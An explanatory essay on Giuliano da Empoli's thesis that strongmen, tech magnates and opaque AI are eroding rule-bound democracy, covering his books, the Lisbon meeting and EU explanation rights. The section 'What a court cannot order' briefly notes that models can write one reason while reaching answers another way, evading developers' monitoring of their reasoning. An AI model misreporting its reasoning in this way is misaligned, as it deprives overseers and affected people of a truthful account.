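# Giuliano da Empoli on artificial intelligence and political chaos

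## Who is Giuliano da Empoli, and what does he mean by predators and chaos?

Giuliano da Empoli is an Italian and Swiss essayist and novelist who worked for years as a political adviser. He writes about who holds power, how they got it and what they do to keep it. Since 2025 he has been best known to readers across Europe for arguing that political strongmen and the owners of the big technology companies are together destroying the rule-bound order in which Western democracies had lived since the Second World War. In his view, artificial intelligence (AI) completes the change. He calls both groups predators, and he uses "chaos" to mean the disorder he believes they spread deliberately.

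He came to the subject through his work in government. He served as deputy mayor for culture in Florence and, from 2014 to 2016, as a senior adviser to Italian Prime Minister Matteo Renzi, according to Liberties' *Europe’s New Court Intellectual* (2026), a critical essay on his work. In 2016 he founded Volta, a think tank in Milan. In 2018 he ran for the Italian Senate in Tuscany and lost. He then left politics and started again in Paris as a writer, according to Gastineau's *Giuliano da Empoli, la revanche du Florentin* (2026).

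Da Empoli develops these ideas in three books. *Les ingénieurs du chaos* (2019, "The Engineers of Chaos") is about the strategists who used social media to help populist parties. *Le mage du Kremlin* (2022, in English *The Wizard of the Kremlin*) is a novel in which a retired adviser to Vladimir Putin, who resembles the real Kremlin strategist Vladislav Surkov, tells a visitor how he helped Putin rise. It came out soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and, according to Gastineau, has sold 930,000 copies. Da Empoli was working on another novel, but reality kept intruding, he said in Prospect's interview *Meet the 21st century’s apex predators* (2025). He wrote a political essay instead, *L'heure des prédateurs* (2025, *The Hour of the Predator*). *Foreign Rights Non Fiction* (2025), the catalogue of his French publisher, Gallimard, lists 190,000 copies sold. A second novel, *Le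 Fondateur*, followed in October 2026.

### The Aztec scribe

*La hora de los depredadores*, the Spanish edition of the essay (da Empoli, 2025), opens in Mexico. In da Empoli's telling, news of Hernán Cortés's landing reaches the emperor Montezuma II, who calls his advisers together. Some want to drive the strangers out at once, which the imperial army could easily do, since there are only a few hundred of them. Others have heard that they wear metal no arrow can pierce, ride beasts like huge deer and kill with fire and thunder. Their leader might even be a returning god. Montezuma avoids choosing. He sends gifts but forbids the Spaniards to approach the capital, and ends up with both humiliation and war.

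Da Empoli thinks Western politicians have behaved like this for thirty years. He compares them to the Aztecs and the technology magnates to the conquistadors. As an adviser, he says, he watched countless meetings in which a magnate stepped off a private jet, annoyed at having to spend time on someone he saw as an obsolete tribal chief. The politician begged for a research centre or an AI laboratory and settled for a selfie. In an interview with the Catalan newspaper Ara, *The miracle, and its spectacle, is the political promise of today's leaders* (2025), he explained that politicians submit for cultural reasons more than economic or technical ones, because they have accepted that they are the past and the magnates are the future.

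Montezuma hesitated while he still had the stronger army. Da Empoli believes governments likewise could have regulated the technology companies without much trouble in the years when they preferred to ask them for favours. His evidence is his own memory of such meetings, mostly without names or dates. It is good evidence of how the two sides behaved towards each other, but weaker evidence of the consequences.

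In the preface to *L'heure des prédateurs*, da Empoli casts himself as a scribe of the losing side, promising to record the conquest as an Aztec scribe would, "by images rather than concepts". He does this over roughly 150 pages and twelve chapters, most of them scenes from the recent past. The Slovak edition, *Predátorov čas* (da Empoli, 2026), titles each chapter with a place and date, from "New York, September 2024" to "Lieusaint, December 2024". NBR's review, *The Borgias of the modern world*, recounts one of the historical chapters, in which the Italian writer Curzio Malaparte goes into exile after Mussolini sacks him and writes a study of coups. Malaparte concluded that the people who overthrow a democracy leave parliament alone and seize the railways, power stations and telephone exchanges.

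The first chapter is a fair example of da Empoli's method, which is to imply an argument through anecdotes. At the United Nations General Assembly, Iranian, French and American bodyguards quarrel over who may stand in front of a door. Two delegations collide in a corridor because neither will give way. Da Empoli remembers a game from his years with Renzi, when he and the prime minister's spokesman matched each day abroad to a television series. About ten per cent of the days were *The West Wing* (able people of good will), twenty per cent were *House of Cards* (brilliant schemers) and seventy per cent were *Veep* (people out of their depth, improvising). He leaves readers to infer from scenes like the one in the corridor that the old order rests on tired, physical, fallible people who have to meet to settle anything.

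Readers have to assemble the book's premises and conclusion themselves from its scenes. A scene can prove that something happened once, but not how often such things happen, and da Empoli chose which scenes to include. He also told Ara that he painted a very dark picture because he wanted to provoke a reaction. Liberties complains that the book never explains what a novelist was doing at the General Assembly; the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had brought him. The complaint is slightly unfair, because in the chapter Macron introduces him to Brazil's president as another writer, but da Empoli does leave readers to guess how close he is to Macron, one of the Aztecs. His September 2025 essay for the *Financial Times* and his interviews that autumn set out the steps of the argument more clearly than the book does.

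### Borgia and the political miracle

Da Empoli uses Montezuma as the model of the ruler who loses and Cesare Borgia as the model of the one who wins. Borgia was a duke who tried to conquer a state for himself in central Italy around 1500, and Niccolò Machiavelli studied him in *The Prince*. Da Empoli calls today's imitators Borgians. They act suddenly, ignore procedure and judge actions only by whether they succeed. In his review of the book, the journalist David Patrikarakos (2025) picks out a phrase from Kremlin insiders that da Empoli uses for this habit, "manual override", which means bypassing the normal processes of law and administration when they produce a result the ruler doesn't want.

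Da Empoli (2025) insists in the *Financial Times* essay *The unholy alliance* that a Borgian must act recklessly as well as decisively. In his view, an official who responds sensibly to necessity is only a technocrat and stuns nobody. He cites Goethe's story of an old duke of Saxony whose counsellors begged him to reflect before an important decision. The duke refused, saying that otherwise there would be no point in being duke of Saxony.

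The Borgian offers voters a "miracle", a word da Empoli takes from theology. Just as God works a miracle by suspending the rules of nature, a politician works one by publicly suspending the law to get a result that the law seemed to prevent. Da Empoli's fullest example is Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, which in Patrikarakos's account was the most violent country on Earth when Bukele took over. In da Empoli's phrase, Bukele replaced the penal code with a tattoo manual. The army arrested people with gang tattoos, and some 80,000 went to prison without trial. Bukele, a former publicist, had the prisoners photographed on their knees, heads shaved, in their underwear, and the pictures spread worldwide on TikTok. Patrikarakos reports that the murder rate has since fallen tenfold and that people across Latin America speak of the Bukele miracle.

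The fall in murders does not show how many of the 80,000 prisoners belonged to a gang, or whether the police could have achieved as much with trials. Da Empoli himself says that some of the prisoners perhaps should not be there. These doubts do not undermine his point, which is about how the spectacle affects voters. People who already suspect that rules protect the elites see Bukele break the rules and the streets become safer, and they take the safer streets as proof that they were right. Opponents who object that he broke the law only repeat what he already boasts about. In the *Financial Times*, da Empoli goes further and claims that a majority of voters now regard rules as a swindle. He cites no survey for this, and his main example, Donald Trump's victory in 2024, had other causes that he lists himself, including inflation.

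### Two kinds of predator

Bukele needed soldiers and a camera, but he did not need to own a technology company. Most of da Empoli's strongmen do not own one, and they want different things from the magnates who do, so the alliance between the two groups needs explaining.

The strongmen, among whom da Empoli counts Trump, Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, Javier Milei of Argentina and the leaders of the European far right, seem new only to people who had grown used to moderate governments. He finds similar rulers in Tacitus and Suetonius, the historians of the Roman emperors. Many of the strongmen stand for old values: the nation, traditional masculinity and the authority of one man over everyone else. The magnates (he names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman) care little for any nation. He calls their outlook "post-human", and told Ara that algorithms and data would govern the society they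 imagine. The difference shows when the two groups meet. Musk addressed a far-right rally in Britain in September 2025, and da Empoli thought one of the most awkward moments of the speech came when Musk began to enthuse about a future full of robots. In the United States, the two groups quarrel over H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners.

Strongmen and magnates both want to be rid of the old elites in politics and the media, and of the courts, regulators and procedures that limit what a powerful person may do. Da Empoli says that people in a revolution do not have to agree on the details of the future, provided they agree on whom to overthrow. He also sees the two groups as similar in temperament, because both got ahead by breaking rules, distrust experts and believe that they can bend reality to their wishes.

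Until recently, da Empoli says, business leaders relied on moderate politicians of the left and right who were hard to tell apart and who governed by law and market rules. He names this arrangement after Davos, the Swiss resort where such people met each winter. In his account, the magnates tolerated it while they felt too weak to challenge it, and Trump's re-election ended their caution. Yet Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, helped Barack Obama's campaign to target voters in 2012, and da Empoli rates that help as no less important than Musk's help to Trump in 2024. This example fits his account poorly, because the same kind of expertise served a moderate lawyer just as well. Da Empoli replies that the magnates' personal sympathies do not matter, because neither group will tolerate limits for long. He may be right, but this is a judgement of character, and he supports it more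 with parallels between the two types of men than with anything they have done jointly.

### How chaos works

A common enemy gives the predators a motive to spread disorder, but it does not explain why disorder would benefit them. Da Empoli offers something closer to a mechanism for that.

Da Empoli writes that when politicians competed in public squares, newspapers and broadcasting, each country's laws and customs limited what they could do. Once political debate moved online, the only rules left, in his view, were those of the platforms. He compares the result to a failed state the size of the planet, where digital warlords and their militias make the law.

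Social media companies use automatic ranking systems to choose which posts each user sees, and these systems tend to favour posts that get a reaction. Because anger gets reactions, an aggressive politician reaches more people than a careful one. Da Empoli's argument depends heavily on this step, but he passes over it quickly. He told Ara that the digital ecosystem rewards aggression, and he writes in the *Financial Times* that virality prevails over truth, but he doesn't measure in either place how much the ranking adds to the anger people already feel.

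The third step is that a campaign of hatred or disinformation costs the attacker almost nothing. The victim can hardly defend himself, because a denial spreads more slowly than the accusation, and he can hardly hold anyone accountable afterwards. Together, the three steps give the advantage to whoever feels least bound by rules. A politician who checks facts and respects procedure is at a disadvantage against one who does neither and has already moved on to the next attack.

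Da Empoli argues from military history that wars become rare when defence improves faster than attack, and multiply when attack is cheaper. Kirkus Reviews notes his point that it takes a missile worth millions of dollars to bring down a drone worth hundreds. Early in the sixteenth century, heavy artillery could suddenly breach city walls, and the small Italian republics fell. He fears that liberal democracies may fall in the same way. He also told Ara that engineers learned to build walls that could withstand the guns, and that the later sixteenth century was a time of relative peace in Italy.

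The comparison explains cost well, but it is less useful for explaining who wins. Siege guns were expensive and so favoured great monarchies over small cities, whereas almost anyone can afford a smear campaign, including a strongman's opponents. Cheap attacks alone would lead to a free-for-all. To conclude that the predators win, da Empoli also needs the premise about restraint, that both sides have the weapons but one has scruples about using them. Parties that live by procedure cannot abandon it without giving up much of what they stand for, while a Borgian has no such commitment to lose.

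This is also why disorder, which insurgents used to want and rulers used to avoid, now suits people who already govern. In da Empoli's account, a ruler whose legitimacy is shaky gains by keeping everyone off balance, because events are sure to turn against anyone who waits. Trump does something startling every day, and it hardly matters whether his measures are consistent or even work, because their speed leaves the public, as da Empoli puts it, hypnotised. In its review, The Irish Times (2025) calls the whole arrangement a "chaos machine". Surkov, the strategist who inspired the novel, had applied similar thinking to foreign policy. Three months before the invasion of Ukraine, he published an article arguing that every society produces disorder inside itself and that great empires survive by exporting it. Da Empoli thinks Surkov was cynically embellishing events he did not control, but also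 that cynics who have worked inside the system often describe it better than outside observers do.

Every step of the mechanism concerns how messages spread on social media, and none requires a machine that writes text or makes decisions in place of a person. Ranking systems learn from data, so AI in a broad sense was there from the start, but generative AI, which produces text and images on request, reached the general public only at the end of 2022. By then da Empoli had been making the argument for years. He published *La rabbia e l'algoritmo* ("Rage and the Algorithm") in 2017, and the subtitle of *Ingenieure des Chaos* (da Empoli, 2020), the German edition of his 2019 book, refers to clever social media experts who help right-wing populists. In *Medias sociaux, machines a chaos*, the French sociologist Dominique Boullier draws on the 2019 book for the same diagnosis, that social networks,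 together with sabotage by dictatorships, are undermining democratic debate. In the 2025 book, the meeting at which AI executives describe their plans comes in the eleventh of twelve chapters.

The 2019 book has its own emblem of chaos, a cartoon character named Waldo. Da Empoli recalls that on 25 February 2013 the Five Star Movement, an Italian protest party led by a comedian, won a quarter of the vote in its first general election. The same evening, British television showed an episode of *Black Mirror* about Waldo, a small blue computer-generated bear who insults the guests on a talk show. Da Empoli thought the episode explained the election better than any essay in political sociology could.

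## Why does he describe AI as a power that nobody can question?

In the *Black Mirror* episode, a comedian controls Waldo's face and speaks his lines, so anyone the bear insults could find out whom to blame. Towards the end of *L'heure des prédateurs*, da Empoli describes machines with no such person behind them. Engineers build them and companies own them, but he thinks none of these people can explain a machine's decision to someone it harms. He calls this opacity, and it leaves the person affected with no reasons to examine or contest.

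### Lisbon, May 2023

The main scene is a closed meeting in Lisbon in 2023, where Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis described the future of AI to Western leaders. Altman is the head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and Hassabis is the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, then days from his hundredth birthday, and Jens Stoltenberg, then secretary-general of NATO, were also there. Liberties identifies the meeting as a Bilderberg event, part of a private annual conference of politicians, executives and academics from Europe and North America. The organisers' announcement, Bilderberg Meetings' *69th Bilderberg Meeting to take place 18 - 21 May in Lisbon, Portugal* (2023), is consistent with this, listing about 130 participants and AI among the topics. Protothema's *Bilderberg Group meeting in Lisbon* (2023)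 includes all four men among the expected guests.

In the central passage, which NBR quotes, some of the most powerful people on the planet listen to "these two popes of AI" and slowly realise that nothing in their own lives connects with the world the two men are describing. In an interview, The Irish Times' *Giuliano da Empoli on ‘predatory’ big tech and Trump* (2025), da Empoli said the two executives argued that AI would solve all of humanity's ills, although they did not themselves understand what would happen. The audience had to trust the technology, which he called "replacing knowledge with faith".

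Da Empoli shared the stage with Altman, according to Liberties and a review in The Economist that Penguin Random House quotes. The meeting follows the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Unless the speakers agreed, da Empoli seems to have broken the rule by naming them, and readers have only his account of what they said.

The two men's public actions that month complicate his portrait, because people who ask only for trust do not usually call for regulation or warn of extinction. Two days before the meeting opened, Altman told a US Senate committee that governments should regulate powerful AI models and suggested licensing them. Before the end of May, both men had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.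 Da Empoli could answer that the warnings add to the awe, since a power that might save or destroy everyone sounds even more like a god.

He gives other technologists church titles too. The Irish Times' *The Hour of the Predator* quotes his description of Eric Schmidt as a "tech cardinal", a quietly calculating man who turned a struggling Google into a brutal giant. Schmidt appears alongside the German far-right party AfD in a chapter set in Berlin in 2024. In Montreal the same year, da Empoli watched a demonstration of Meta's virtual reality glasses. This scene moves the subject from conference halls to ordinary life, because the glasses put a company's images in front of the wearer's eyes.

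### From results to prayer

*Giuliano Da Empoli e l’Intelligenza Autoritaria* (Demichelis, 2025), a sympathetic review of the Italian edition, contains the longest quotations from the AI chapters. In them, da Empoli argues from a fact about software to a claim about political power.

Da Empoli starts from the claim that nobody, not even the designers, knows how AI makes its decisions. This is roughly true of individual decisions. Programmers of older software wrote the rules themselves, so they could identify the rule behind a result. A modern system learns from examples, through a training process that adjusts a huge number of internal values until the outputs score well on a chosen measure. Engineers know exactly how the training works and can inspect every value, but the values contain nothing that a judge or a doctor would recognise as a reason. Researchers can partly explain a decision,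 usually after long work.

In his account, people accept such a system because it works. He writes that AI promises to predict without understanding, and that only the result counts. Someone who still insists on reasons is then like the lawyers who object to Nayib Bukele's mass arrests. They may be right about procedure, but they seem to be keeping the public from something that works.

A person who cannot examine the reasons for a decision can only accept or refuse it, and da Empoli thinks that accepting it resembles religious faith. He compares AI to the God of Søren Kierkegaard, the Danish philosopher who held that reason alone cannot bring anyone to belief. He writes that engineers who take no interest in history or philosophy do not notice that they are proposing a return to the time before the Enlightenment, when people prayed to forces they could not explain. He was still using religious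 language in June 2026, when he told Peduzzi (2026), in *L’AI è una grande partita di potere*, that the Americans are waiting for a moment of transcendence. In that moment, he said, whoever first builds a superintelligence will reach God and live in God's light, with the power this implies.

He concludes that AI itself is Borgian, whoever uses it. Like Cesare Borgia, it ignores rules and procedures and is justified only by its success. It also wins people over as Borgia did, by stunning rather than persuading them, as Opexnews' *« L’heure des prédateurs » de Giuliano da Empoli*, a French review, puts it. Da Empoli therefore proposes that AI should stand for "Authoritarian Intelligence". This goes well beyond his older argument that social media software helped unscrupulous politicians beat scrupulous ones. If he is right, even an honest mayor who hands decisions to such a system will start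 to govern without giving reasons.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from success to faith. Patients accept general anaesthetics although scientists still do not fully understand how they work, and nobody calls this prayer, because doctors have tested the drugs and would have dropped them if too many patients had died. A lender or a hospital can test a machine in the same way, on cases where people already know the answer. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author found it. Success under test is a reason for trust that a sceptic can examine. But in Lisbon, Altman and Hassabis were describing a future that nobody could test, so "faith" is a fair word for what they asked of the audience.

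Da Empoli has also weakened the last step. He told Peduzzi that the same technology has very different effects in different societies, and gave the example of printing, which changed Reformation Europe in one way and imperial China and the Muslim caliphates in others. Chinese writers, as he reads them, do not share the American hope of transcendence. They ask whether general intelligence would put everyone out of work at once, and they remember the Great Leap Forward, Mao's forced industrialisation, in which tens of millions died. If the religious awe comes more from California than from the software, then AI is Borgian only in some societies, which is a more modest claim than the book's and easier to defend.

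Kissinger had made a similar argument in 2018, five years before Lisbon, in his Atlantic essay *How the Enlightenment Ends*. He described hearing a talk on a program that was learning to play the board game Go, and worried that AI might reach its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. He asked whether humanity might go the way of the Incas, who had found the Spaniards incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring. Da Empoli's comparison with the Aztecs is very similar. He admires Kissinger's curiosity and thinks that powerful men today lack it, a judgement that Liberties quotes with some disgust. NBR and Liberties both discuss Kissinger's appearances in the book without saying whether da Empoli credits the essay.

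### Kafka and Fénelon

Da Empoli considers Franz Kafka's *The Trial* and *The Castle*, rather than science fiction, the novels that really anticipate life under AI. Both appeared in the 1920s, after Kafka's death. In *The Trial*, two men arrest Josef K., a senior bank official, who never learns the charge. Da Empoli stresses that the judges understand no more than the accused, yet events proceed inexorably. In *The Castle*, a land surveyor tries to reach the authorities who control his fate. When he looks up at their building, his gaze finds nothing to hold on to and slides off.

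Kafka's courts destroy Josef K. without the hatred or ambition that science fiction has often given to machines that turn against people. This suits da Empoli's purpose, because a system can rule people without wanting to. However, every official in both novels is a human being. Kafka worked for an insurance institute in Prague, where part of his job was handling firms' appeals against the risk class it had given them. He knew, long before computers, how an organisation can produce decisions that nobody in it can explain. Opacity is therefore older than AI, and AI may only make it easier to produce and more common.

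The comparisons to Kafka and Borgia also fit together poorly. A Borgian breaks procedure in public and wants everyone to know he did it, while Kafka's court is almost all procedure and nobody in it takes responsibility. Most automated decisions resemble those of Kafka's court, since a scoring program applies the same calculation to everyone. In both comparisons, though, the person affected gets no reasons, and da Empoli's argument depends only on that point. The rest of the Borgian comparison describes the men who sell AI better than it describes the machine.

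Da Empoli also draws on François Fénelon, an archbishop who tutored the grandson of Louis XIV. Fénelon warned that people cannot expect a superior power to stay moderate. He was writing about neighbouring kingdoms, and thought that even a decent king who became much stronger than his neighbours would eventually abuse his strength, so they should form an alliance before it was too late. Patrikarakos reports that da Empoli fears people have forgotten this lesson just as such a power is approaching.

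The warning applies easily to the companies that own AI, but less easily to the machine itself, because Fénelon's king has appetites and a scoring program probably has none. A program can still be immoderate. If its makers train it to raise a single number, it will do so even when that harms something they forgot to count. But the remedy is to change the number or restrict what the program may decide, and both are more ordinary tasks than restraining a conqueror.

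### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank sends her details to a credit-scoring company, whose software returns a score below the bank's threshold, and the website refuses her within seconds. She calls the bank, but the clerk can see only the score. She writes to the scoring company, which replies that its method is a trade secret.

Her situation is much like Josef K.'s, and it can arise without anyone being cruel or even careless. Neither she nor the clerk knows which fact counted against her, so she cannot dispute it. She cannot reach the people who designed the score, and they have never heard of her.

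In the European Union, though, a ruling in a very similar case gives her legal recourse. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated check had found her credit too weak. The firm behind the check, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not properly explain the result. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that data protection law entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand the explanation, so a complex mathematical formula is not enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interests against hers.

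The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to ask for a clear explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring counts as high-risk under the Act. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Because the right depends on that classification, people refused credit can hardly rely on it before then, although the data protection ruling already binds companies.

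So da Empoli is wrong to suggest that nobody can question such a decision. Much of the opacity in the Austrian case came from a company that preferred not to explain itself, and a court can compel a company to do so. But the Austrian judges referred the case to Luxembourg in 2022 and did not get an answer until 2025. The dispute was over a ten-euro phone contract, and most people would have given up. The explanation may also be limited. If the bank tells the applicant that two more years at the same address would have got her the loan, she knows what to change. She still does not know why her address should matter, and if the bank used a large learned model, it may not know either.

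### What a court cannot order

Courts can order companies to disclose what they know, but they can do less about what the companies themselves cannot see, and da Empoli's argument is stronger on this point. Many recent AI models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. Developers read these steps, or have other software read them, to catch a model that is cheating or pursuing a goal it should not. The steps are an imperfect record of what happens inside the model, but they are the closest thing to reasons that it provides.

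A model can write down one reason for its answer but reach that answer in a different way. The company then has no better explanation to give the applicant than the one the applicant already has. A right to an explanation therefore helps only to the extent that the record shows how the model actually reached its answer.

Still, da Empoli writes as though people had no say in how opaque these systems are. A bank can score applicants with a short table of points that any clerk could follow, but it chooses a learned model instead because it expects better predictions. Companies could refuse to use models that nobody can interpret for certain decisions, and governments could require them to refuse.

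### Forecasts and judgement

Da Empoli's account also depends on AI being good enough for people to surrender to it. In a phrase quoted by NBR, he says technologists expect "the crushing superiority of algorithms" over the judgement of politicians and chief executives. Political forecasting is a fair test of this, because it is a large part of their work and forecasts can later be checked against events.

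A program can pass such a test by forecasting better than the people da Empoli has in mind, even if it makes some mistakes. Ministers and chief executives are not chosen for the accuracy of their forecasts. The technologists' claim is therefore most plausible for questions with a clear answer and a deadline.

If they are right about such questions, that counts against da Empoli's claim that the predators have left people with more information than ever but less able than ever to predict what comes next. NBR paraphrases this claim and disputes it. Anyone with access to a program that forecasts better than politicians do should be more able to predict events. But no program can answer a question that nobody thought to ask, and a Borgian specialises in shocks that nobody thought to ask about.

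Other work calls for judgement that is harder to score. A minister reading a briefing has to pick out which findings matter, and a banker has to decide whether an unusual applicant deserves an exception. Often nobody learns whether they were right. An applicant who is refused a loan, for example, never has the chance to repay it. People who leave such decisions to a machine have no full record of its success, and they trust it in something like the way da Empoli describes.

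## How does he think power passes from governments to the owners of AI?

Da Empoli thinks that technology companies are gaining power at the expense of governments, and he describes this as happening in stages. First, people move their lives onto screens, where companies make the rules. Politicians then come to see the companies as the future and ask them for favours. Eventually, governments cannot do some of their most basic work, such as guarding a border or planning a military operation, without the companies.

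### Life on a screen

Da Empoli told Ara that the screen now stands between people and almost everything else, including their families, the services they use and the news. He said that anyone who moves into that space enters a territory where the technology companies are sovereign and there is no democracy. He also told Prospect that the companies' power is "pure sovereignty" over individuals as well as societies. In the book, he writes that AI is in the hands of private companies that have raised themselves to the rank of nation states.

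"Sovereignty" is a strong word for this. A company can close someone's account or hide their posts with no trial and often no explanation. Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump in January 2021, while he was still president, without needing anyone's permission. But neither company could tax him or imprison him, and both rely on the state's courts to enforce their contracts. Their power is more like that of a landlord whose tenants would find it hard to move. That is still a great deal of power when a few companies own most of the places where people argue about politics.

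### The selfie

For the second stage, da Empoli relies on meetings he saw as an adviser, in which politicians asked magnates for investment and got only a selfie. He told Prospect that the politicians did not really understand the technology, and he told Ara that the photograph at least made them look modern for a moment.

The magnate comes because he wants friendly laws and public contracts. The politician has a say over both, yet it is the politician who begs. Da Empoli calls such scenes "rituals of degradation" in a passage that The Irish Times quotes. The Spectator Australia finds him almost contemptuous of the European leaders who tried to appease Elon Musk or reason with him. Da Empoli also told Ara that people who had worked inside the companies expected governments to regulate the companies, but that this never happened. He cited *Careless People* (2025), a memoir by former Facebook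 employee Sarah Wynn-Williams.

Some politicians have benefited from their ties to technology executives. Da Empoli's example is Barack Obama, whose 2012 campaign had help from Google's Eric Schmidt. In a passage that Liberties quotes, he adds that the competition authorities dropped their legal action against Google two weeks after the election. In fact, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, closed its investigation of Google's search business on 3 January 2013, eight weeks after the election, and had never taken that case to court. Da Empoli does not show that the help and the decision were connected. If they were, Obama and Google were trading favours as equals, which does not fit his comparison of politicians and technology owners to Montezuma and Cortés.

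Politicians' requests for investment sometimes succeed. In February 2025, Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres, although a large share was to come from investment funds and the United Arab Emirates rather than from technology magnates. But a politician who gets a data centre may still end up more dependent on the owners of AI. If his country hosts the data centre but rents the models that run in it, the country has to find the electricity, and the models' owner can still change the price or the terms.

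### Armies, borders and intelligence

In the last stage, da Empoli argued, governments that rely on private companies to organise sensitive information risk losing control of functions at "the very heart of state sovereignty". He said this in Montreal in November 2026, in an interview with The Canadian Press (Glorieux, 2026, *European author Giuliano da Empoli explores Silicon Valley's pursuit of power*). His example was Palantir, an American company that helps governments, police forces and businesses manage and analyse data. The CIA's investment arm gave it early funding, and critics attack its work on software that supports the Trump administration's deportations. Da Empoli said he was fascinated that Palantir and its co-founder Peter Thiel have so much power when the public knows them less well than Google or Meta.

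He does not explain how a government would lose control, but it is easy to imagine. For example, a border agency that keeps its visa, police and travel records in separate systems might buy software that joins them. Officials would learn to use the software, and the agency would rewrite its procedures around it. After a few years, changing supplier would mean retraining the staff and perhaps working with incomplete records for months. The officials would still make every decision, but the company could raise its price, and the agency would probably pay.

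A supplier can also refuse a government's request. In 2022, Ukraine's armed forces were relying on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend it to the coast of Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He declined, and later said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right to worry about escalation, but a private owner had decided whether a country at war could carry out an operation, and no voter in Ukraine or the United States could remove him.

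The comparison with the conquistadors fits Palantir badly because the CIA was an early investor in the company, whereas Montezuma did not fund Cortés's expedition. The American state helped to create the supplier it now needs, for reasons that seemed good at the time. It could presumably also fund a rival or train its own engineers, if it were willing to spend the money and wait.

Da Empoli had already explored this theme as the editor of *L'Empire de l'ombre* (2025, "The Empire of Shadow"), a collection of essays on war and land in the age of AI. Its premise is that world power really lies in the digital infrastructure that Silicon Valley has built.

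### Human versus algorithm

Da Empoli believes this shift is changing what politics is about. He told Ara that the great divide of the twentieth century was state versus market, or which decisions governments should make and which they should leave to companies and individuals. He expects human versus algorithm to replace it. In his view, societies will argue over which decisions people should make and which they should leave to machines, including decisions about who gets what.

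He calls this choice political because it settles who has power, and he fears that societies will end up with an outcome they never chose. Suppose a border agency wants a program to decide who gets a visitor's visa. Engineers can count the visitors who overstay and estimate how many honest applicants, such as a grandmother going to a wedding, the program turns away. They can reduce one number by letting the other rise. But they can't determine by measurement how many honest applicants a country should turn away to prevent one overstay. Somebody has to decide that, and in a democracy voters should be able to remove whoever does.

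The new divide does not replace the old one as neatly as da Empoli suggests, because algorithms have owners. If the agency let its own program decide about visas, the danger would be opacity, but no power would pass to a company. If it bought Palantir's software and left each case to an official, people would still decide, but the agency would depend on Palantir. Da Empoli often writes as if opacity and dependence were the same danger.

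He also told Ara that the American model of AI is converging somewhat with the Chinese one. The two models differ in who can overrule the owners, though they may well feel alike to someone applying for a visa. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group, the finance company founded by Jack Ma, days after Ma criticised them in public. That quarrel seems to have been more a conflict between state and market than one between humans and algorithms.

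### *Le Fondateur*

Da Empoli's second novel is about a man who owns such algorithms. *Après “Le Mage du Kremlin”, quand sortira le nouveau roman* (Lepense, 2026) gave its publication date as 15 October 2026, though a first review was out by 1 October. The central figure is G., a political adviser who has fallen from favour and is hired by a secretive magnate named Alexandre Zimmer. G. leaves Rome for Marbella, on the south coast of Spain, where Zimmer's company, Panoptik, has its headquarters among a colony of founders and other powerful people. Panoptik officially analyses data, but *Avis “Le Fondateur”* (Desbrières, 2026) describes it as in practice a surveillance company that runs on AI. Its project is to "venir à bout des humains", which can mean getting the better of humans or finishing them off.

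The company's name comes from the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham devised in the late eighteenth century. A single guard in a central tower can see every prisoner, but the prisoners never know whether he is watching, so they have to behave as if he were. Michel Foucault used the design in *Surveiller et punir* (1975, *Discipline and Punish*) to describe a whole society under surveillance. It fits a data company only loosely, because Bentham's prisoners can see the tower, whereas a traveller may not know that an agency has linked his records together, and so can't adjust his behaviour. Bentham's plans for running the prison are less well known but suit da Empoli better. Bentham hoped to run it himself under a government contract, and spent years lobbying for one. He also wanted to let the public in to watch the guards, but citizens have no comparable way to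 watch a company that does secret work for an army.

Lepense warned before publication that Gallimard had not named a real model for Zimmer. Desbrières had no doubt that Zimmer is Thiel, and da Empoli has since told Glorieux that Thiel and Palantir inspired the book, though Zimmer is still an invented character. In Desbrières's summary, Zimmer wants to run the world like a business, openly believes that the strong should crush the weak, and would get rid of democracy so that nothing holds innovation back.

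Thiel's published views partly overlap with Zimmer's. In his 2009 essay *The Education of a Libertarian*, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. *The Nerd Reich*, a hostile book by the journalist Gil Durán, traces his outlook to *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), which predicted that the internet would make nations obsolete and free the elite from loyalty to any country. According to Tanguay, in a favourable review also titled *The Nerd Reich*, Thiel took up these ideas like a convert. Thiel also became a patron of Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who proposed replacing American democracy with a corporate dictatorship. Zimmer's wish to run the world like a business is closer to Yarvin's proposal than to a world of small, weak governments. Thiel's case is also odder than Zimmer's, because he welcomed limits on the state but co-founded a company that makes it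 better at watching people.

### What the novel adds

The essay mostly leaves out people like G., who know how the old system works and take that knowledge to its enemies. Its opening scene shows a hesitant ruler and divided advisers, but Cortés also needed interpreters and many thousands of local allies to conquer Mexico. Real politicians have made moves like G.'s, including Nick Clegg, once Britain's deputy prime minister, who joined Facebook in 2018 and ran its global affairs. G. shares an initial with da Empoli and has done the same job, but da Empoli left politics to write against the magnates.

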